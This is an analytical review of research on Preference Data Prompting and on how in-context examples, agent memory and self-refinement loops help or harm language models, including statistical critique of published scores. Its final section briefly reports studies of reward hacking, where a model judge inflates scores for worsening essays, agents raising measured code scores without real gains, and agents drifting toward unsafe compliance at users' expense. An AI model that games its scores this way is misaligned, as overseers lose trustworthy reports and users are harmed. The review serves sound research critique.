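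Current models can learn more than format from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which fruit names stand for points on a hidden graph, and the model has to name the point two steps to the right without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy exceeded 80% with 32 examples. The models tested did clearly better with the real sequence of points than with a scrambled one, so the examples helped them use structure in the question, not just rule out unlikely answers. The examples didn't contain good and bad attempts, though, so the result shows that this general kind of learning is possible, but not that preference pairs cause it.

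### When good examples do harm

PDP's gains are surprising because good examples can make reasoning models worse. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models with up to 32 billion weights. For each question, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones to the prompt, with full reasoning traces by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5% with one example and by 4 to 8% with three.

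Two explanations have been proposed for why an example in the prompt can fail to help a model. The model may treat a similar example as the same problem and copy steps that don't apply, or it may fail to extract a useful strategy from the example and adapt it. In one case, the question forbids choosing three chairs in a row, while the example forbids adjacent pairs. The model applied the example's stricter rule to the chairs. Either explanation could account for this error.

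The case of copying that Wang, Liang and colleagues print is less convincing. The problem is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model took the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18 from the example in its prompt. They treat this as a mistake, but it is correct for this problem. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the sums of the digits in alternate positions to differ by a multiple of 11. Because 36 is even, the difference is also even, so it must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18, though the model may have reached this step without justifying it.

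A partial remedy is to remove the example before the model answers. The model writes its reasoning with an example in the prompt, then answers from the question and that reasoning alone. This worked better than keeping the example throughout, but worse than using no example.

In the full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), the model also solves the new question without the example in view. It first compares the two questions, then reads the example trace and writes down which techniques should transfer. It solves the new question from those notes alone, and can then check and revise its reasoning in an optional last stage. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 42.0% with no example, 48.0% with I2S and 51.3% with I2S plus revision. GPT-4.1's score rose from 34% to 48% with I2S.

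Much of this gain might come from the extra computation. The DeepSeek model scored 46.7% with a majority vote over three answers and 52.0% with a vote over 32, which is slightly more than I2S with revisions. Still, the notes turn a harmful example into a harmless or mildly useful one.

When Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models short worked solutions in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% without examples to 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. This seems to contradict the finding of harm, but the score without examples is suspiciously low. The 7-billion-weight model from the same family got 6.7% on AIME 2024 in these tests, compared with the 42.0% that Wang, Liang and colleagues measured on the following year's contest.

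The plain prompt contained only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer". With it, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote reflections such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per AIME problem, which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop. Adding five examples to the prompt reduced the average to 2.6. The examples probably fixed a prompt that didn't work, a benefit mostly of format and length. An 8-billion-parameter model that already scored 36.7% with the plain prompt fell to 23.3% with five examples.

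Examples also affect how long a model reasons. Ge and colleagues found that when the prompt contained short examples, many correct solutions to a set of maths problems clustered around 100 tokens of reasoning. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model with 80 billion weights, longer example traces generally raised scores on standard maths problems. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long a model reasoned, so the developers tested without them.

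Even short, correct examples can mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models classify film reviews after reading 32 labelled examples. They edited some examples to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For instance, they changed "I can say … that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say …" and its label from positive to negative. With all 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less harm, so the content of the edited examples must have misled the model.

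The largest recent models in these tests were almost unaffected by the edited reviews, which is encouraging for PDP with current models. But Qiu and colleagues found that examples didn't always help large models either. On hard logic problems, Gemma-4-31B got 87.3% right with no examples and 85.9% with eight unedited ones.

The position of an example can matter too. When 28 of the 32 film reviews were edited versions, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the edited ones were in random positions and 58.1% when they were closest to the question. PDP always puts its longest pair closest to the question.

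### Why PDP might escape the harm

Zhang and colleagues report overall gains for all four of the reasoning models they tested. They suggest that PDP works best for models that can tell good traces from bad ones. But an outside check chose the pairs, so this ability could matter only when the model reads the prompt, and they didn't test whether it matters there. Their experiments also differed in several ways from the ones that found harm, and those differences could explain the gains instead.

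PDP uses a model's own traces, while Wang, Liang and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1. A model may follow reasoning more easily when it is in the model's own style. Familiarity can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because two of the models that got worse had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. A direct test would give each PDP model another model's traces with the same lengths and scores as its own.

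The traces in PDP are also short. They stop after at most 1,600 tokens, often before an answer, so the model has less to copy. Adding the full traces to PDP's prompt, or cutting the DeepSeek-R1 traces at 800 tokens, would show how much length matters.

Tight budgets may be more important. If examples make a model reason more briefly, it will get further in its first 1,600 tokens, even if it would have done better with unlimited reasoning. The models in *From Harm to Help* could finish their reasoning, so they had less to gain from brevity. If this explanation is right, PDP's gains on maths and science should shrink or reverse as the budget grows. Running the same prompts with a limit of 16,384 tokens would test that. Brevity doesn't explain the trip-planning results as well, because PDP's advantage there appeared mainly at the larger budgets.

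PDP may also include the partial remedy already. Zhang and colleagues write that the model produces its answer with only the shortened reasoning as context. If they did this when testing the finished prompts, the model no longer saw the pairs when it answered. Repeating the test with the pairs left in for that step would show whether removing them helps.

### Controls that could settle the question

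Four controls that Zhang and colleagues don't report would help distinguish between learning from the comparison and the other effects of a long prompt.

| Control | What changes | What it would mean if the gain remained |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | The better trace is marked as poor and the worse one as good | The model doesn't need the labels |
| Random pairs | Both traces come from the same question, but chance decides which ones appear and which is marked as good | Choosing traces by their scores adds little |
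| Pairs from unrelated questions | A trip-planning prompt contains maths pairs of the same length | The gain doesn't depend on the topic or its conventions |
| Equal-length filler | Neutral text replaces the traces | The content of the examples doesn't matter |

Swapping the labels is the most direct test, but a model that can recognise the better trace may ignore them. If the swap doesn't change its scores, the researchers should also show it the pairs without labels and ask which trace is better. A model that usually picks the right one could still be learning from the contrast between the traces. If it can't tell them apart and the swap makes no difference, any improvement probably doesn't come from the comparison.

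PDP(+), the version without rejected traces, is only a partial control because it also halves the length of the examples. A fairer control would replace each rejected trace with a second good one, much as Alazraki and colleagues matched the length of their prompts. This matters most on GPQA, where adding the rejected traces raised GPT-OSS-20B's final score from 34.2% to 60.7%. Lucky guesses make many GPQA pairs close to random, so it is hard to attribute such a large gain to a contrast in quality. Testing with random pairs would show whether the gain depends on that contrast.

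For trip planning, a fifth control would be to tell the model, in one sentence added to the ordinary prompt, that a travel day counts for both cities. If that sentence produced most of the gain, it would do so with far fewer tokens than the 7,200 used for traces.

Every version should use test questions that don't appear in the examples. The AIME problem in the printed pair comes from the 2024 contest, which is also the test set, and the preferred trace contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they removed the example questions before testing. If they didn't, a model could raise its score by copying an answer.

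Trip planning is the best place to start because it has 800 test questions, while AIME 2024 has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. With three traces per trip and eight checkpoints, each control would need 2,400 new traces and 19,200 answers. This is as much sampling as Zhang and colleagues used for one of their prompts, and the rule checker could score every answer.

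## What Preference Data Prompting achieved in tests

The published scores measure how much PDP helped, but without those controls they can't establish whether the comparisons were the reason. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini from xAI; GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta. They ran each model on NaturalPlan's trip-planning tasks, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond with four kinds of prompt: ordinary chain-of-thought, LEAP's written principles, PDP(+) with only the preferred traces, and full PDP.

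For each combination, they report the final score, the average score across all budgets, and the Anytime Index. The final score is the score at the largest budget, which is 800 tokens for trip planning and 1,600 for maths and science. They sampled three traces per question, although they give this number only in a passage about trip planning.

### PDP against ordinary prompting

The table shows the Anytime Index on a scale of 0 to 100, first with ordinary prompting and then with PDP.

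| Model | Trips | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 68.4 → 78.1 | 11.0 → 12.3 | 63.5 → 64.4 |
| Grok-3-mini | 84.7 → 89.7 | 80.9 → 87.1 | 90.6 → 89.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.9 → 78.3 | 54.4 → 52.9 | 63.8 → 66.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.7 → 50.8 | 40.4 → 40.6 | 58.2 → 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.6 → 71.4 | 7.2 → 5.2 | 61.7 → 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 → 60.2 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 54.7 → 54.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1 → 80.2 | 28.7 → 29.0 | 52.5 → 52.4 |

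PDP's index was higher in 16 of the 21 combinations, equal in one and lower in four. All seven models improved on trips, by an average of 8.8 points, but GPT-OSS-120B accounted for about half of the combined gain. The other six improved by an average of 4.8 points.

The average gain was only 0.6 points on AIME and 1.4 on GPQA. Across those two tasks, PDP scored higher in nine comparisons, the same in one and lower in four. If PDP made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 13% of the time.

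GPT-OSS-120B's initial score on trip planning was oddly low. With ordinary prompting, it scored slightly below GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same family, and well below GPT-4o. If it was missing the rule about travel days, we shouldn't expect a 32-point gain from a model that already applies that rule.

### Larger gains at larger budgets

PDP is supposed to make good answers come earlier. Its average gains over ordinary prompting, in points, are nevertheless largest at the end:

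| Task | Final score | Average score | Anytime Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 13.7 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better answers at early and middle budgets. But when they discuss the trip-planning curves, they write that PDP only matches ordinary prompting at 100 to 300 tokens and pulls ahead later, with Grok-3 improving from 200 tokens. The table fits the second account, because the final score rose more than the average score. The average would have risen more if PDP had helped mostly at small budgets, and both would have risen by the same amount if it had helped equally at every budget.

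The paper also describes a case where PDP works as intended. Grok-3-mini reportedly reaches about 95% on trips at 800 tokens with either prompt, but reaches 90% by 350 tokens with PDP. These figures conflict with the results table, which lists final scores of 81.5% with ordinary prompting and 90.7% with PDP.

On GPQA, much of the final gain comes from avoiding a decline. GPT-OSS-20B ended at 28.4% with ordinary prompting, barely better than guessing among four options, and at 60.7% with PDP. But its Anytime Index with ordinary prompting was 58.2. Assuming a Q_max of 1, the index can't exceed the best score at any checkpoint, so the model must have scored at least 58% at some smaller budget. Stopping there would have given most of the benefit without any examples in the prompt. The 30 example questions that PDP uses could roughly indicate where to stop.

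### Preferred traces alone, and written principles

LEAP and PDP(+) help to separate the effect of the rejected traces from the effect of adding examples or advice. This table shows how much each method changed the Anytime Index relative to ordinary prompting, averaged over the seven models:

| Method | Trips | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | +0.4 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| PDP(+) | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
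| PDP | +8.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

PDP did better than PDP(+), which uses only the preferred traces, in 14 of 21 combinations and worse in seven. Four of those seven were on trips, the task with the largest gains, where the preferred traces alone account for 8.3 of the 8.8 points gained. The largest improvement in the experiment was GPT-OSS-120B's on trips, and the rejected traces added nothing to it. The model scored 78.4 with only the preferred traces and 78.3 with both kinds.

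On maths and science, however, preferred traces alone made the average index slightly worse, in line with earlier evidence that good examples can harm reasoning models. Adding the rejected traces produced a small gain instead. By the Anytime Index, PDP(+) beat ordinary prompting in 12 comparisons, tied in one and lost in eight, and half of the wins were on trips, although Zhang and colleagues write that it consistently improves on ordinary prompting.

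PDP beat LEAP in 16 combinations and lost in five. For models with strong reasoning, the paper's headline gains over LEAP are 17.6 points in the final score, 11.4 in the average score and 7.9 in the Anytime Index. These match the averages for Grok-3-mini and the two GPT-OSS models. Elsewhere, the paper also counts Grok-3 as a reasoning model, and including it lowers the gains to about 13.6, 8.7 and 6.0 points. Across all seven models, the Anytime Index gain is 4.0 points.

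LEAP is also a weak baseline here. Averaged over the three tasks, both GPT-OSS models did worse with it than with ordinary prompting. The three models behind the headline figure gained 5.4 points on the index over ordinary prompting, compared with 7.9 over LEAP. That is still a decent improvement, but 3.6 of the 5.4 points come from GPT-OSS-120B's gain on trips.

### Do stronger reasoners benefit more?

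Zhang and colleagues think that PDP helps reasoning models most because these models are better at telling good traces from bad. At first sight, their overall averages support this explanation, since the index rose by 5.1 points for the four models they class as reasoning models and by 1.6 for the other three.

That difference depends heavily on two models. Without GPT-OSS-120B, the average gain for reasoning models falls to 3.1 points. Grok-3 may also be wrongly grouped with the reasoning models. The Decoder reports that the larger Grok 3 works without explicit reasoning, unlike Grok 3 Mini, while *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes a separate version called Grok 3 Reasoning Beta. The paper lists the model only as "Grok-3". With ordinary prompting, Grok-3 averaged 11.1% on AIME, compared with 75.2% for Grok-3-mini, so it was probably the version without reasoning. Moving Grok-3 to the other group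 and leaving out GPT-OSS-120B gives average gains of 2.6 points for reasoning models and 2.2 for the rest.

For Grok-3-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, PDP beat PDP(+) in eight of nine comparisons, with an average advantage of 3.2 points. For the other four models, including Grok-3, it won six of 12, with an average advantage of 0.4 points. This is consistent with the idea that models that reason at length are better able to use the rejected traces.

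This pattern is only promising, because the models were grouped after the results were known and one group has just three models. The longer prompt might also explain those three models' results. Testing random pairs of the same length would help check this.

### How much could be chance

Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 30 problems and three traces each, an AIME score rests on 90 answers. If those answers were independent, a score near 40% would have a standard error of

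√(0.4 × 0.6 / 90) = 5.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it would run from roughly 30% to 50%.

The answers aren't independent, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating all the answers to one question as a cluster. If a model's three answers to a problem were always all correct or all wrong, there would be only 30 independent results and the standard error would be 8.9 points. The true standard error is probably between that and the value calculated by assuming independence. *STEPS* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning, reports a 95% interval of 62.7% to 89.4% for a score of 77.1% on the same contest.

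PDP's changes to the AIME index range from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 6.2. The index combines several checkpoints, but they come from the same traces, so combining them won't reduce the error much. Most of these changes are far too small to interpret individually. GPQA is more precise, but *STEPS* still reports an interval of 48.0% to 59.7% around a score of 53.9%. Five of PDP's seven changes on GPQA were smaller than 2.5 points.

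Comparing methods question by question would narrow the uncertainty. If two prompts find the same problems hard, part of the error in their scores cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two scores. With two AIME standard errors of 8.9 points and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 8.9 points, compared with 12.6 if one ignores the correlation. Nobody can do this calculation for PDP from the published results, because they don't include scores for individual questions.

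Formulas like these also become unreliable when a test is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, a range that includes both AIME and GPQA-Diamond. For example, Grok-3-mini's final AIME score with PDP was 100%, so the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves all 30 problems can still make mistakes on others.

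The trip results are much more reliable. With 800 test questions, the standard error of a trip score is at most 1.8 points, even if the three traces for each question always get the same score. The gains of 5.0 to 32.4 points for Grok-3, Grok-3-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B are therefore unlikely to be noise in the test. The other three models gained 1.8 to 3.2 points, and judging those gains would require paired results.

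None of these error estimates includes the random variation in how the prompt was made. The results seem to come from one set of pairs for each model and task. A different draw of example questions, or a different choice among tied pairs, might have given a noticeably better or worse prompt. Sarukkai and colleagues found this kind of variation when they built several collections of examples for the same agent. For PDP, this variation could be larger than the differences between methods on maths and science.

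### Scores that need explaining

Some of the published numbers don't fit the described procedure. With 90 answers, every AIME score must be a multiple of 1.11%, but only four of the 28 final scores are. Grok-3's score of 24.0%, for example, would require 21.6 correct answers. The number of traces may have been different for AIME, or some answers may have been left out, perhaps because a program couldn't read them. If answers were left out, two methods' scores might cover different problems.

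With PDP, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 have the same final score (69.4%) and the same average score (66.2%) on GPQA. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. GPT-4.1 has the largest gain in the GPQA index, and without that model the average gain falls from 1.4 points to 0.8.

The strangest result is Grok-3-mini's final score of 99.3% on GPQA-Diamond, with ordinary prompting and at most 1,600 tokens of reasoning. xAI's figure for the model at high effort, listed on Microsoft's *Grok 3 Mini* page, is 80.3% on GPQA. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 76% on GPQA-Diamond on its *Grok-3 mini* page, and 97% for the best model it follows. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. A score of 99.3% would place a small model from 2025, with its reasoning capped, above all of these.

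Grok-3-mini may have started reasoning again when asked for its answer. That could explain a return to its usual score of about 80%, but not a score of 99%. A score that high is suspicious because Wang, Xue and colleagues found evidence of a wrong official answer in this benchmark. The test may have used an easier subset, left out failed answers or accidentally shown the model the correct ones. PDP can't be the cause, since the score comes from ordinary prompting, but the same fault could affect other scores in the table.

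The AIME scores may also include copied answers, because the question in the printed pair, *2024 AIME II Problem 14* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh), comes from the contest used as the test. Zhang and colleagues call their five AIME example questions "validation examples", which suggests that they kept them out of the test, but in that case the test would have used at most 29 of the 30 problems.

If all five example questions came from the 2024 contest and stayed in the test, copied answers could raise a score by as much as 16.7 points. In six of the seven models, the final AIME score rose by at most 6.9 points, or about two problems. Grok-3-mini rose from 80.6% to 100%, and five copied answers could explain most but not all of that gain. xAI reports 90.7% for the same model at high effort.

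### The missing comparison at equal cost

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test PDP against a majority vote over several traces. Without a stored prompt, PDP's maths and science examples take more compute than three extra traces, so the natural comparison is with a vote among four ordinary traces. With a stored prompt, PDP would have to beat ordinary prompting given about 540 extra reasoning tokens, which is a much easier test.

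Trip planning has an even stronger alternative. The rule checker that scored the example trips needs only the constraints in the traveller's request, so it could also score several plans for a new trip and return the best one. If each plan independently had a 40% chance of meeting every constraint, at least one of three would succeed 78% of the time. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Still, anyone with a working trip checker should probably try this before PDP.

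PDP makes more sense where answers can be checked for a few examples but not for new questions. Maths and science questions fit this description, but PDP's gains in the Anytime Index on these questions were close to zero.

### What a sound replication would need

There appears to be no published replication of PDP, or direct follow-up to it, as of early December 2026. A convincing one would not have to be very large, but it would need to do several things differently:

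1. Keep the example questions out of the test, and publish a list of both.
2. Use more maths problems, for instance by combining several years of contests. Sampling more traces from the same 30 problems reduces the randomness in each problem's score, but it can't show whether the gain extends to other problems.
3. Include current models and tasks that they still find difficult. Grok-3-mini ranks 126th of the 240 models that Epoch AI tracks, and the best models have almost no room to improve on GPQA-Diamond.
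4. Build at least five prompts for each model and task from different example questions, and report how much their results vary.
5. Give every method the same test questions and number of traces, count unreadable answers as wrong, and publish the score for each question.
6. Limit the length of the answer as well as the trace, and add a baseline with no reasoning.
7. Compare PDP with majority voting, a larger reasoning budget and, for trips, the best of several plans according to the checker, all at the same total cost.
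8. Include the swapped-label and random-pair controls, with random pairs as long as the real ones.
9. Report the raw score at every budget next to the Anytime Index, with intervals for the paired differences. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired and clustered intervals from a table of individual results, so this step takes little extra work.

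## Repeated use: drift and reinforced errors

Zhang and colleagues reuse one set of pairs for every question, so a mistake in one pair appears in every prompt. The mistake can't grow, because no output goes back into the examples. But if a program reversed the labels on the 300-token trip pair, sampling several plans and taking a vote wouldn't correct for it, since the model would have read the same reversed pair before writing each plan. However, someone would only have to find and fix the error once.

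An obvious extension is to repeat the procedure. With the pairs in its prompt, the model should write better traces, and the best and worst of those could replace the old pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this. Each set of pairs would shape the traces that supply the next set, so an error could recur in more traces than before.

An outside check on answers reduces the risk of reinforcing errors, since a trace that leads to a wrong answer should not become a preferred one. But it doesn't check the reasoning. If the preferred GPQA traces often contain early guesses, the model may learn to guess early, and some of its correct guesses may become the next preferred examples.

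### How a rare error can take over

Buvanesh and colleagues observed this kind of growth in a similar loop, called recursive self-aggregation. GPT-OSS-20B wrote a pool of solutions to a programming problem. It then wrote a new pool of the same size, reading a random selection of the old solutions before writing each new one. Accuracy generally improved over ten rounds, but larger pools ended with lower accuracy. Increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 percentage points and took about 16 times as much compute.

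One problem shows how repeated use can reinforce an error. The model had to reply with a complete Python program, but a few of its replies tried to call a tool to test the code instead. The benchmark doesn't support tools, so these replies failed. They made up 5.8% of the first pool of 128 and 40% of the last. They stayed rare in pools of 8, possibly by chance. At a rate of 5.8%, a pool of 8 has a 62% chance of starting with no such reply to copy, while a pool of 128 starts with about seven.

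Buvanesh and colleagues then had the model rate each pool and pass on only the better half. Tool calls fell to almost nothing, and final accuracy on the problem rose from 40% to 87%. The model's own judgement therefore worked well as a filter here, with no outside check. But this fault was easy to spot, because a tool call looks nothing like a finished program. A plausible assumption that the model usually makes would be much harder to filter out, because the same bias would affect its ratings.

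A simple model describes the growth. If a share p of the traces contains an error, the odds of the error are p/(1 − p). Suppose each refresh of the pool multiplies those odds by a constant k:

odds after t refreshes = kᵗ × starting odds.

An increase from 5.8% to 40% raises the odds from 0.062 to 0.667, a factor of 10.8. If the first of the ten rounds produced the initial pool, there were nine refreshes, and k, the factor by which each refresh multiplies the odds, is the ninth root of 10.8, or 1.30. With ten refreshes, k would be 1.27. Growth at a rate of 1.30 is easy to miss early on, because the error would affect 12% of traces after three refreshes and 92% after 20.

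Filtering changes k. Let c be the factor by which copying alone multiplies the odds, and suppose a judge keeps a share g of the good traces and a share b of the bad ones. Then

k = c × b/g.

With c at 1.30, the error shrinks only if the judge keeps bad traces at less than about 77% of the rate at which it keeps good ones. The table starts from 5.8% and applies nine refreshes:

| Judge | Good traces kept | Bad traces kept | k | Final share with the error |
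|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the error | 50% | 50% | 1.30 | 40% |
| Catches it sometimes | 50% | 40% | 1.04 | 8% |
| Catches it more often | 50% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Shares the error | 50% | 60% | 1.56 | 77% |

The main danger of refreshing PDP's pairs by self-judgement is that the judge may slightly prefer an error, which does more damage than having no judge. This is a particular risk because the model that made the mistake is the judge most likely to favour it.

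These figures come from the two ends of one curve on one problem, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what PDP would do. Keeping k constant is also a simplification, since a model may be more likely to copy an error once several of its examples contain it. PDP also labels its rejected traces as poor, which could reduce copying if the labels are right.

Chance can also reduce diversity, even when copying favours no particular item. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains, replacing a pool of N items with N random copies of its members removes on average 1/N of its diversity. After nine refreshes, a pool of 8 would keep 30% of its original diversity and a pool of 128 would keep 93%. Refreshing a PDP prompt would pass everything through a single preferred trace at each checkpoint. The model would add new variety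 as it wrote, but a quirk in one of those traces could still spread to the whole next generation.

### Agents that learn from their own records

Agents with a memory already run loops like this. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. All three used GPT-4o-mini in most experiments, and each worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

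That is useful when the stored output is right. To see what happens otherwise, Xiong and colleagues varied what went into memory. They started each agent with 100 or 180 examples and either added nothing, added every attempt, let a language model decide which attempts were good enough, or added only attempts that agreed with the known answer. The table shows how often the agents succeeded:

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
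|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass an outside check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing on all three tasks, although the difference on network attacks was negligible. The loop worked very well with an outside check. The language-model judge nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, but driving was worse with it than with a fixed memory, so its value depends on whether it can recognise good work in a given field. A car's path is a list of coordinates, and it is hard to tell from reading them whether the path is good.

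Xiong and colleagues also separated the effect of bad examples from that of irrelevant ones. They let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. From the start, the agent did better with the corrected records. The gap widened during the run when the agent stored every attempt or everything the language model approved, as one would expect if errors were contributing to later errors. With the outside check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

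A fixed memory can still hurt performance if it starts out wrong. When Xiong and colleagues added noise to the driving agent's initial examples and stored nothing new, performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks. PDP's pairs are also created once and then fixed, so checking them before use matters more than monitoring them afterwards.

Deleting a bad example may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule can return after it is deleted. An agent follows the rule, a program records what the agent did, and the agent later studies that record and derives the same rule again. The equivalent in PDP would be removing a faulty pair but keeping the traces the model wrote while that pair was in the prompt.

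The study ran three models on household tasks, online shopping and school science for ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then tested them on separate tasks with the memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with raw records of past attempts, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both. The best system, which stored only the raw records and wrote temporary rules when a task seemed to need them, succeeded 59.9% of the time. An agent with no memory succeeded about 41% of the time, so every kind of memory helped on average, despite the paper's title.

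When the rules were kept instead of discarded, the weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Stored rules also lowered performance when a stronger model had approved them. On the shopping tasks, permanently adding the rules that GPT-5.5 rated as good to the best system cut its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

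These results show that stored rules can hurt, but they don't prove that bad rules do so by leading to more bad rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for this effect by recording which rules the agent had seen before each attempt. They flagged a rule as bad if agents did at least 5 points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they checked, rules derived from attempts where the agent had seen a flagged rule were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents working on them would retrieve certain rules and also fail more often. In a separate test of 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered the success rate only from 23% to 20%, or about one task, while correct rules raised it to 40%.

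*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that one error can spread, though in a more artificial task. At each step, a model learns of one new purchase and gives the running total. A program then condenses the exchange into a note of at most 200 characters for the next step. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the start. When the notes kept the total but dropped the purchases behind it, about 7 of 8 totals were wrong for both an 8-billion-weight Llama model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a control without the planted error, no totals were wrong, so passing notes along did not cause errors by itself.

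At the end, Kwon told the model where the error was and asked for the true total. After eight steps the model never recovered it, because the notes no longer contained the purchases. Notes that kept the purchases and dropped the total worked much better in short chains, where both models could always correct a single-step error. By eight steps these notes failed too, because the list of purchases no longer fit into 200 characters.

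A running total is close to a worst case because every step depends on the one before, whereas PDP's examples only influence an answer and the model can ignore them. Planting the error also affected the result. When Kwon let the Llama model make its own arithmetic mistakes, it declined to answer in all ten cases instead of repeating the wrong total. Still, the experiment supports storing the full question, the answer and the checker's output alongside PDP's pairs. PDP's prompt leaves out the answers that earned the scores, so nobody can recheck a label from the prompt alone.

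Written advice can also get worse without anyone adding an error. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all of its advice after every task. At step 60 the advice was 18,282 tokens long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no advice. This is a single case, but the risk is general, because models often shorten a long text when asked to rewrite it.

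Instead of rewriting the advice, they keep it as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. The model proposes small additions, and ordinary code merges them into the list. PDP's pairs are already separate entries and nobody paraphrases them, so they don't decay in this way. Using a model to shorten the traces to save tokens would bring the problem back.

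### Better scores for worse work

In the loops discussed so far, the aim stays the same but the agent gets worse at achieving it. A loop can also drift towards a different aim, usually whatever the judge scores highly.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 human-written essays and used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author revised it. Teachers and humanities graduates then rated the essays by the same criteria, without seeing earlier drafts.

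Human raters and the model gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions went on, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human ratings of its later drafts were still rising. These models are old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

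Sharing a history with the author seems to have misled the judge. When Pan and colleagues gave the same GPT-3.5 model each essay without its revision history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, even if one of them saw more than before. For PDP, this suggests that a model judging new traces shouldn't have the current pairs in its prompt, because it may reward traces for resembling examples it has just seen labelled as good.

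Scores computed by a program can be misleading too. An earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026) looked at agents that repeatedly try to improve code by running it and measuring the result. The measured score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another. An outside check therefore protects a loop only as far as it measures what people want. PDP's trip checker counts constraints, so a loop that relied on it might produce itineraries that satisfy every stated constraint but would be unpleasant to travel.

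Agents that act in the world can change in more serious ways. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents became less likely to refuse unsafe requests as they accumulated experience, and that some began to pursue whatever had earned good feedback before, at the user's expense. In a customer-service test, particular incidents in the agent's memory sometimes appeared to set off an abrupt change, which a gradual trend line could miss. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests for such problems across 36 types of risk in seven domains, using memories that mix correct and misleading content.

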